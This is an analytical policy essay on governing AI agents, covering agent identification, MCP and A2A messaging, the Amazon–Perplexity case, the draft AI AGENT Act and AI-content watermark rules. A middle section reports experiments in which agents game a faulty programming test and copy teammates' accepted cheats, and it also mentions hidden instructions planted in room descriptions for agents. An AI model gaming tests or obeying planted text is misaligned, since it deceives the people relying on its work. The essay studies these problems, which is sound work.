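Signatures can still help sites let good agents in. A presentation on Google's reCAPTCHA at an earlier IETF meeting described agents as "guilty by association", because anti-abuse systems look for automation of any kind. An honest travel company therefore has a reason to sign its agents' requests, and the hotel can limit its suspicion to other visitors. The hotel can't treat a missing signature as evidence of fraud, though, because most web requests, including those from people, are unsigned.

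A signature could also expose impostors, but only if the real company signs every request. If Google signed every request from its agent, the hotel could reject any unsigned request that claimed to come from Google. Google signs only some of them and advises sites to keep checking network addresses, according to Rijo. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests around October 12, and that few carried a signature by the end of the month. These gaps are a reasonable case for requiring large operators to sign all their requests. Such a mandate would also help sooner than a V2X mandate, because an operator that signs all its requests becomes hard to impersonate even if no other operator signs.

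Agents that work inside a person's own browser are harder to identify. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, explains that the service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the person. A hotel, for example, may see an ordinary logged-in customer. Bot detection may sometimes indicate that software is clicking, but it can't establish what the customer allowed the software to do.

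A law could require vendors to make their agents identify themselves even when they use a browser. The law would apply to the company behind a popular assistant, but not to a user who runs a modified open-source agent at home. Some users would also have good reasons to object. Flanagan mentions people who need an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. Compulsory identification could reveal their disability or get them blocked. Sites also have a commercial motive to block agents, since an agent that compares prices never looks at the advertisements.

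### Tracking and gatekeeping

An agent's requests can reveal a lot about the person using it. Flanagan compares a record of someone's visits to several airline websites with a record of their instructions to an agent. The instructions might ask for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the person to a job interview without their employer finding out. Each company may need one of these facts, but if the agent used the same identifier everywhere, someone could combine them.

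Web Bot Auth limits this risk by identifying the operator. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, and if a million travelers share one agent's key, a site learns almost nothing about any of them from the signature. But a hotel troubled by one abusive customer can then only block the agent for everyone. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare's answer is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act on a single account behind a shared agent.

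Whether an identifier of this kind enables tracking depends on how the operator computes it. A safe version would include the site in the calculation:

identifier = H(operator's secret, account, site)

H is a hash function, as in the tamper-evident logs. The hotel would see the same value each time the traveler returned, and could block it, but the airline would see a different value and couldn't match the two. If the operator left the site out of the hash, the identifier would work like a tracking cookie that the traveler can't delete. A mandate for identifiers should therefore prohibit using the same value across sites. Even then, the operator would know everything its agent did, and the hotel and the airline could match records by the traveler's name if both needed it for the booking.

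Registries create a different problem, because whoever decides which agents are trustworthy can decide who gets to compete. Web Bot Auth doesn't require a central list, and any hotel can fetch a key and decide for itself. But a small hotel is likely to leave the decision to the company that filters its traffic. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" partly by compliance with Cloudflare's own policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators have to apply, meet volume thresholds and keep up their traffic to stay on the list. If sites block a new travel agent because it isn't on the list, it could struggle to get enough traffic to qualify.

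Cloudflare has a legitimate reason to be selective, since a list that accepted everyone would be useless for filtering. But it also co-wrote the protocol and sells a service that charges crawlers for access, so it has an interest in which agents the list accepts. The problem would get worse if a law required agents to have an identifier and let one company decide which agents to recognize. Such a law would at least need published criteria, a right of appeal and room for competing lists.

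### Limiting the action instead

A service can avoid many of these problems by limiting what both people and agents may do. Loosemore would have services put measures in place before any consequential action, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. Cloudflare has made a related argument that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," so a visitor's behavior is what matters to a site.

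A deposit of 50 euros per room would protect the hotel from thousands of fake reservations better than an identifier would. A thousand fake bookings would require 50,000 euros in deposits, whoever made them and whatever browser they used. A card limit of 600 euros would have stopped the traveler's 684-euro charge without anyone knowing that an agent was involved. Unlike an identifier, both measures work against agents that refuse to identify themselves.

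Deposits and confirmations also have drawbacks. Honest guests have to pay the deposit too. Frequent confirmations remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and people who see too many will probably approve them without reading. The confirmation has to reach the traveler through a channel the agent can't use, because an agent with access to the traveler's email could click the link itself.

Loosemore thinks payments show that the approach can work but isn't sure it will transfer to benefits, health or housing, where some actions have no natural cap. A hospital, for example, can limit how many records an account may open, but it can't undo the disclosure of one. Limits on single actions also don't prevent harm that builds up across many services, or help an investigator find out whose agent caused it. Loosemore would therefore apply the limits in every case and also check an agent's identity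 and permission whenever the agent offers them.

Most of these limits would impose duties on hotels, banks and public services, and a legislature could write them into consumer or payments law. The agent's developer might not have to change anything.

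## Messages between agents and access to platforms

With an identifier, a hotel can tell who is behind a request, but the agent and the hotel also need a common format, and the hotel has to be willing to answer. Engineers have made good progress on formats. Whether a platform has to answer is a legal question, and a US bill introduced in July 2026 would settle it for the largest platforms.

### MCP and A2A

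The two most important protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A lets agents work with each other as peers. An agent uses MCP to call a function, such as a room search, and A2A to hand a whole job to another agent, which decides how to do it.

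A company that wants agents to use its service can run an MCP server. The server provides a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it needs. A room search might need a city, two dates and a number of guests. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The harness sends the call and adds the reply to the text the model reads next. This design makes MCP easy to use but also creates a security weakness, because the model may mistake text in a reply for an instruction.

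Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. No single AI company now owns either protocol, though engineers from AI companies still do much of the work on them.

MCP is probably more widely used than A2A. When Anthropic gave MCP away, it counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million downloads a month of the main software kits. Download counts are a poor measure of use, though, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. Google counted more than 150 organizations supporting A2A in July 2025, but an organization can support a protocol without sending many messages. None of these figures measures how often agents of different companies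 do business with each other.

### A hotel search over A2A

In the Lisbon booking, the travel company's agent could use A2A to give the hotel search to the other company's sub-agent:

1. The agent fetches the sub-agent's "agent card", a small file that is usually at a fixed address on the other company's website. The card lists the sub-agent's skills, its web address and the login methods it accepts.
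2. The agent logs in and sends a message asking for three nights in Lisbon for no more than 600 euros in total, including fees. It can write this as ordinary text, as structured data or as both.
3. The sub-agent opens a task, gives it a number and reports the status as "working". It then searches for rooms, perhaps through a hotel's MCP server.
4. If the sub-agent needs to know whether the traveler would share a bathroom, it changes the status to "input required". The agent replies under the same task number.
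5. The sub-agent attaches an offer for 570 euros and marks the task as "completed".

The two agents don't see each other's reasoning, memory or tools. A2A therefore separates interface from internals about as cleanly as modularity theory recommends. But the status "completed" means only that the sub-agent has finished, not that anyone has checked the offer.

### What a messaging standard can guarantee

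| Property | How the protocol supports it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Both companies use the same fields for messages, tasks and status | How to express a price limit or a cancellation rule |
| Sender | The agent logs in with a method such as OAuth, and a company can sign its agent card | Whether the traveler permitted the request |
| Integrity | An encrypted connection protects the message on its way | Whether someone had already misled the sender |
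| Trace | Message and task numbers let the companies match their logs | Whether both companies keep those logs |

A message with all four properties would pass a conformance test, but it can still be false, harmful or dishonest. For example, a hotel's agent can promise a sea view that doesn't exist. A room description can contain a hidden instruction to add an expensive airport transfer. The sub-agent can leave out the cheapest hotel because it pays no commission.

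A more detailed standard could prevent honest misunderstandings. In the booking that went over budget, a required field for the total price including fees would have made the agent's mistake less likely and easier to catch. It wouldn't have stopped a sub-agent from lying about the total, although the hotel's final charge would have exposed the lie.

Blycha and colleagues argue that the protocols can establish that an agent exists and is technically authorized, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

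A standard covers only the channels that use it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Valid messages can spread bad behavior among agents that mostly behave well alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agent total mostly counts an agent once for each round it worked.

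Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem. Those that cheated typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

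Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code submissions. Software labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. The table gives Vaid's main comparisons for that model.

| Situation | Share that cheated | Comparison | Share that cheated |
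| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | The record shows only honest work | 4% |
| The record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% | The acceptance stands | 96% |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | The same, after a first problem with an empty record | 32% |
| New problem for a fresh agent that has only the first agent's notes | 39% | The same, with notes from an agent that saw an empty record | 32% |
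| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbor cheats | 44% | No neighbor cheats | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, honest agents post warnings | 12% after three rounds | Honest agents stay silent | 30% after three rounds |

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

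Agents that see a cheat in the record may copy it because they treat the "accepted" label as permission, or because the record gives them working code for a test that can't be passed without cheating. Both explanations are probably true. Changing only the label had a large effect, but most agents still copied a cheat labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

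Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterward. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did when it was labeled accepted. A warning in the team chat reduced copying, while an honest agent's note in the record made almost no difference.

In the large networks, each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How far cheating spreads evidently depends a lot on the task.

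The design of the experiments also limits how far the results generalize. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so no company's models should be assumed to be immune.

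Every entry in Vaid's shared records could have met a strict messaging standard. A standard could still help a little, for example by requiring the "accepted" label to include which check the work had passed, or by giving agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work. But different models behaved very differently after seeing the same kind of record, and a messaging standard can't change that. Vaid suggests that the difference may be partly due to alignment training, which is part of a model's internals.

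### Amazon and Perplexity

Even a perfect protocol doesn't oblige a platform to accept an outside agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the assistant from Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated federal and California computer crime laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop.

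The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Because of this design, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws.

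Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. In the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, a platform will therefore find it hard to use these laws against an agent that works through the user's own browser, but it has no duty to make the agent's work easy.

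### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would create such a duty. Senator Mark Warner's office published it as a discussion draft on June 29, and he introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's official record of the bill lists no other sponsor. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. The details that follow come from the June draft. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced bill describes the same main parts.

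The draft applies to online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. It covers shopping, social media, personal finance and AI services, so the company behind a popular chatbot would have to give other companies' agents access to it. A booking site with enough US customers would also be covered, but a small hotel in Lisbon would have no new duty.

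Users of a covered platform could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and change account settings for them. The platform would have to maintain an interface through which the agent could do this "on the same terms as a user". Access terms would have to be fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory. A platform that connected its own agent would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface. Platforms would also have to publish documentation, though not their source code, and give notice of changes. A change would violate the law if its purpose or substantial effect was to unreasonably undermine agents' access.

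A platform could limit an agent's traffic or charge for heavy use, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour.

A platform could block an agent for any of these reasons:

- its provider has not registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency
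- it repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity
- the user has withdrawn consent
- it fails the platform's own privacy and security standards.

The last reason is the easiest to abuse, so the draft adds safeguards. The standards must be reasonably necessary to address a threat, and the platform must file them with the FTC, which would publish them. A platform that blocks an agent under its standards must tell both the provider and the FTC why. The provider would have time to fix the problem, tentatively 14 days, and could appeal. The FTC could restore access if it found the denial arbitrary or unsupported.

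The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. The draft requires registration before access but doesn't clearly require a finished evaluation, so an agent might handle people's accounts for six months before anyone examined it. The draft also counts individuals who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so someone with a modified open-source agent at home would have to register with the FTC to use the official interface.

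NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols for connecting agents to popular services, or to publish model standards where none exist. These would cover delegation credentials, checks of an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation and auditable records. These are mostly the gaps that Otsuka and colleagues found in existing identity standards, and 180 days is very little time to fill them. The draft defines an open protocol as one that governs how large platforms exchange data with each other. Read literally, this excludes protocols that only connect an agent to a platform, which is presumably a drafting error.

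### Duties to the user

If the bill did no more than this, it would be an interface mandate with a registry attached. But it also regulates how agents behave. An agent must:

- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale
- not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
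- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request
- not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission, and then only if that agent has the same duties.

Users could not waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service. The FTC could remove a provider from the registry or seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

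In the Lisbon example, the duties would apply if the agent booked through a covered platform. The travel company would need the traveler's permission before using another company's sub-agent. The traveler could ask for the records of the 684-euro charge, which no current incident reporting scheme would provide. An agent that chose worse hotels to earn commissions would break the law. Proving this violation would take an outcome test, because Warner's office would allow commissions as long as the agent puts the user first.

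A lawmaker who wanted to regulate only interfaces would have to remove this part of the bill. That would be a mistake, because mandatory access gives agents more power over people's accounts, and without duties, disloyal agents would get that power too.

### Goodman's analysis

*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), by Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman, traces both parts of the bill to older ideas. The access rules resemble the Federal Communications Commission's Carterfone decision of 1968, which made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices, and the 1996 law that let people keep their numbers when they changed phone companies. Goodman credits such measures with creating competition. The duties to users come from the idea of an "information fiduciary", a company that must put its users' interests first, much as a doctor or lawyer must.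 Congress has never adopted that idea for online platforms.

Goodman mainly doubts whether anyone can verify that an agent is loyal. Models' explanations of their actions aren't yet reliable, and when several agents interact, investigators often can't trace a bad outcome to one of them. An agent also has to infer what its user wants, and a wrong guess can look the same from outside as disloyalty. If it books a hotel near the station, it may have wrongly guessed that the traveler cares about trains, or it may be favoring a partner.

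This problem affects the loyalty duty more than the record-keeping duty. The draft requires records of actions, which the harness can already log, and doesn't mention reasons. With a few hundred bookings, a tester could also distinguish random mistakes from a pattern that favors the agent's partners. Goodman thinks the lack of technology can be overcome if government institutions can improve auditing methods.

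Relying on the FTC may be a weakness. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter (2026), the president can fire FTC commissioners, and Goodman thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume the agency is more independent than it is. An agency under political control could delay one company's registration or remove a rival's agent. Goodman also expects enforcement to be difficult, because similar interoperability rules in the EU's Digital Markets Act have been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

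### Security and cost

Amazon's case against Perplexity shows that one likely objection from platforms is the risk to private data. The judge who granted the injunction found strong evidence that Perplexity had sent users' private data to its own servers. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the assistant "uniquely reckless" when it asked for a rehearing. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that mandatory access could give attackers more ways into a platform, and that sellers could plant text to make agents buy things or reveal personal information.

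These are serious risks, but refusing access doesn't remove them, because agents can use the website through a browser. A dedicated interface with its own credentials may well be safer, since the platform can see which agent is acting and cut it off without locking out the user. The bill's weakness is that it doesn't address agents that control a browser, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a provider that wants to avoid the registry could use a browser agent instead. Making the official interface faster and more reliable than the website would probably bring in more agents than banning browser agents would.

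Platforms would also have to build the interface and carry the extra traffic, and the draft's usage fees could cover some of that expense. The fees probably wouldn't cover lost advertising revenue, which may matter more. Perplexity maintains that Amazon sued to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. A platform's dislike of price comparison is a poor reason to block an agent, but a platform that loses advertising revenue could raise prices or charge sellers more.

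Davis Wright Tremaine's most practical objection is that the bill would require platforms to accept orders from agents without specifying who pays for an agent's mistakes. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider. The bill also doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract.

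### One protocol or any published protocol

A law could require every platform to use the same protocol, or it could let each platform choose one and publish it. The draft AI AGENT Act is much closer to the second approach. NIST would identify protocols, but the draft wouldn't require platforms to adopt them.

The best argument for a single protocol is that companies would have fewer connections to build. If 200 companies make agents and 50 platforms each design their own interface, each agent maker needs 50 connections, for a total of 10,000. With one protocol, each of the 250 companies implements it once. Building many connections is hardest for small agent makers, the companies an access rule is supposed to help. A single protocol is also easier to enforce, because a conformance test can clearly show whether a platform complies, while a dispute over "reasonable" terms can last for years.

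The telephone precedent supports this concern. The Carterfone decision gave customers the right to connect their own equipment, but AT&T, the monopoly, still controlled the terms of connection and made them rent a protective device from it first. The Federal Communications Commission solved the problem only in the mid-1970s, when it set technical standards and began registering equipment.

One argument against requiring a single protocol is that the current ones are still changing quickly. Blycha and colleagues cite a version of MCP dated July 28, 2026, which is at least the fifth since November 2024. Lock-in would do less harm than it would have with car radios, but a flaw in the only legal protocol would expose every platform at once. MCP and A2A also do different jobs, so requiring only one of them would leave some exchanges without a standard. China has moved toward a single national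 standard with its rules on agent interconnection, and the results may show in a few years how serious these problems are.

The cost argument is also getting weaker. AI systems can now write much of the code that connects one documented interface to another, so 50 connections are less of a burden than before. Bad documentation and sudden changes are harder to overcome, and the draft addresses both.

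Open access through any published protocol is therefore the better rule, but the protocols need some common content. The law could require each one to carry the total price with fees, the currency, the dates, the limits of the user's permission and a reference number for the session. V2X is a good precedent, since its message content stayed in use after the radio technology it was written for was replaced. Platforms should also have to support at least one protocol on NIST's list, so that none can offer only an interface that nobody else uses.

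The requirement to give rivals a functionally equivalent interface may do more than the other provisions. If a platform must treat outside agents no worse than its own, it has a reason to keep the interface working, and the FTC can compare how well the outside agents and the platform's own agent perform. If a platform has no agent of its own, the FTC would have no comparison to make and would have to rely on NIST's list.

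## Provenance signals in AI-generated content

A hotel's agent can follow every messaging standard and still send a photo of a sea view that an AI image editor created. A provenance signal would let the traveler's software detect that AI made or altered the photo. Developers mainly use two kinds of signal, a signed record attached to the file and a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content. The signed record fits well with the proposal to regulate only interfaces, but a text watermark does not, because the software has to apply it while the model is choosing words.

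### Signed records

The leading standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Suppose the hotel in Lisbon photographs a room, then uses an AI editor to remove a construction crane from the view.

1. **Creation.** If the hotel's camera supports C2PA, it writes a "manifest", a set of statements about which device took the photo and when. It adds a hash of the image and signs the manifest with a private key.
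2. **Editing.** The AI editor writes a second manifest, which records that AI altered the image, refers to the first manifest and contains a hash of the new version. The editor signs it with its own key.
3. **Checking.** The traveler's software computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature, and whether a trusted issuer vouched for the signer. If anyone has changed the image since the last signature, the hashes won't match.
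4. **Loss.** The hotel uploads the photo to a booking site, which shrinks it and saves a copy without the manifests. The traveler sees an ordinary photo of a room with a view.

Signed records are weakest at the last step. A screenshot removes the manifest too, so a missing record is no evidence that a photo is genuine. A valid record can also be wrong, as a signed V2X message can. The signer could have lied, or used a signing camera to photograph an AI image on a screen.

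C2PA otherwise suits an interface mandate. The editor attaches the record after the model has finished, so the same format works with any model. Anyone can check the record with public software.

### How a text watermark works

An image watermark makes small changes across many pixels, and these changes can survive resizing or a screenshot. A watermark in plain text has to influence the choice of words.

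*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes the best-known watermarking method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, usually with a high score. Before each pick, the watermarking software uses the preceding text and a key to select a share γ of the vocabulary as the "green list", then adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token.

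The bonus multiplies a green token's odds against any token off the list by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. If "pleasant" and "charming" would be equally likely without the bonus and only "charming" is green, the software picks "charming" 88% of the time. The bonus has little effect where the next token is almost certain, such as halfway through the hotel's address, so predictable text carries a weak watermark.

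To check a text, a detector with the key works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. If the text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose a hotel review has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. Chance would produce about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Calculated exactly, the chance of 130 or more green tokens in unmarked text is about 1 in 75,000.

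This would be good evidence about one review, but a site that checked a million human reviews would still wrongly flag about 13 of them, even if false positives were only as common as the theory predicts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that tests based on z produce more false positives than that, and recommends an exact test with a slightly different way of drawing the green list.

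The result weakens quickly when the text is short or edited. The table starts from the same review and assumes that each green list depends only on the preceding token.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original review | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| An excerpt with the same share of green tokens | 40 | 26 | 1.9 |
| The review after someone replaces every fourth token | 200 | About 115 | 2.1 |
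| The review pasted into 800 tokens of human writing | 1,000 | About 530 | 1.9 |
| A longer review with the same share of green tokens | 800 | 520 | 8.5 |

Replacing a quarter of the tokens removes half the signal because each replacement also changes the green list for the next token. Asking another model to paraphrase the whole review would probably remove nearly all of the signal.

A developer can strengthen the watermark by increasing δ, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that a very high δ restricts the model to green tokens and makes the text worse. At moderate strength, a careful design can avoid most of this loss of quality. Google DeepMind tested its own method, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and reported in 2024 that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

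### A duty about output that reaches inside

If a law requires AI-generated text to be detectable, a developer that complies by watermarking has to change how its system chooses each token. The law would then affect the system's internals, even though it appears to regulate only output, so a legislature that had promised to leave the internals alone would have broken its promise.

A watermarking requirement intrudes little on a company that runs its own model, because the software that picks tokens from the model's scores can add the watermark without any retraining. It intrudes much more on a company that publishes its model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them with software that adds no watermark, so the developer would have to train a lasting mark into the weights themselves.

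Developers have less intrusive options. A provider could keep a copy of everything its model writes and let people search for a match, but this would require storing an enormous number of private conversations. It could also attach a signed record to a finished document, but copying the text into an email would remove the record. Whether the law regulates a model's internals therefore depends on which of these methods it accepts.

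### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or altered. Systems on the market before that date had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Content already in circulation on August 2 needs no mark, according to the law firm COBALT. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

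The article prescribes a result: the provider's solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. In guidelines adopted in July, the European Commission (2026) lets providers choose their technique and apply it after generation, during generation or in the model itself. It doesn't require them to keep a full history of the file.

The guidelines also narrow what needs a mark:

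- A system that brightens a photo, corrects grammar or translates a text doesn't have to mark the result. One that removes an object and so changes the photo's meaning does, which would cover the hotel's crane.
- Source code and very short outputs, such as image captions, are exempt.
- An agent's reasoning, its web requests and messages that only other agents read are exempt. In the Lisbon booking, the sub-agent's offer needs no mark, but a description of the hotel that the agent writes for the traveler may.

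Article 50 also requires disclosures that people can notice. Article 50(1) requires a system that talks to people to let them know that it is an AI, and a hidden watermark isn't enough. Article 50(4) requires an organization that uses AI to make a deepfake to label it visibly. The definition of a deepfake includes realistic fakes of existing places as well as people, so the hotel would probably have to label its improved view. The labeling duty also covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

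The techniques come from a voluntary code of practice published in June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code generally requires both digitally signed, timestamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique has all four required qualities. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

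That threshold is sensible, because a text with the hotel review's 65% share of green tokens needs about 178 tokens to reach a z of 4. But PLMJ, another law firm, notes that the less intrusive options, storing logs or fingerprints of the output, don't satisfy the code without other measures, and that the code recommends building the watermark into the model. A company that signs the code therefore accepts a rule about its model's internals that the Act doesn't contain.

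The code also comes close to choosing a standard for metadata. It doesn't mention C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria. Leaving the standard unnamed still has some value, since a better one could replace C2PA without a change in the law.

By the Commission's count, 95 organizations have signed the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list. A provider that doesn't sign has to show national authorities that its own measures are adequate.

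How well marking works could be hard to judge. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no widely accepted benchmarks for marking, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. Coglianese and Lazer held that a good performance standard requires a result the government can measure cheaply. A regulator could do that with modest effort by generating a few thousand images and texts with each system, cropping and compressing the images, paraphrasing the texts, and publishing how many marks each detector still finds.

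### Finding the right detector

People need a detector to check content for a watermark, so providers that sign the EU's code of practice must offer one, generally for free. For text, they may restrict the detector to verified experts, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), because text watermarks are less reliable, especially in short passages. Restricting access also improves security, since a public detector lets a forger keep editing a text until the watermark disappears.

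Each company's detector reads only its own watermark. IPTC says fact-checkers have to upload an image to every provider's system in turn. This is slow and makes a false positive more likely. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flags one genuine image in 1,000, about 2% of genuine images will be flagged at least once.

The code requires signatories to fix this by February 2, 2027. Freshfields explains that they can route queries through a common programming interface, put a public "signpost" in the content that names the right detector, run a shared detector, or use an equally good alternative. The signpost seems the most promising because it would send each image to a single detector and leave every company free to improve its own watermark. It is also a proper interface standard. But anyone who can read the signpost also knows what to remove.

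### China and California

China prescribes the technique in much more detail. Its labeling measures, which four government agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on September 1 together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. They require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The standard specifies wording, position and size. On an image, the height of the label's characters must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side. An audio label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The metadata must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

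The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so the hidden label is as easy to strip as any other metadata. To compensate, they require platforms to check uploaded files for the metadata and label the content as AI-generated if they find any. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares that AI was involved, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform itself detects signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. These three levels are a good idea because they show users how strong the evidence is.

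A user in China can also ask for a file without the visible label. The provider may agree if it makes the user responsible for labeling and keeps a record for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It applies to images, video and audio but not to text, so it avoids the hardest technical problem, marking text, and does not interfere with how a model chooses words. Providers must offer a free detector and give users the option of a visible label. They must also include a hidden disclosure that states the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique number for the content. The law requires this disclosure to be very difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible, but does not prescribe a technique.

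AB 853, a 2025 amendment, moved the start date from January to August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50. It also extended the law to other companies. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer owners a way to sign what they record.

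| Law | What it prescribes | Does it cover text? | Duty on platforms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 50(2) | A result; the voluntary code adds techniques | Yes | None; the guidelines encourage them to preserve marks |
| China, measures and GB 45438-2025 | A technique, including wording, size and metadata fields | Yes | Look for marks and label the content |
| California, SB 942 and AB 853 | The contents of the disclosure and a result | No | From 2027, show provenance data and not knowingly strip it |

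Unique numbers and timestamps raise a privacy problem because a record that helps a traveler judge a photo might also help a government find the person who made a satirical video. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) criticized a draft of the EU code for leaving unclear what counts as personal data in signed metadata. The Commission's guidelines say marking should not involve information about the creator, and the final code encourages companies to keep any personal details separate from the AI mark. Mandates elsewhere should copy this limit, since people only need to know that AI made the content.

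### Labels in use

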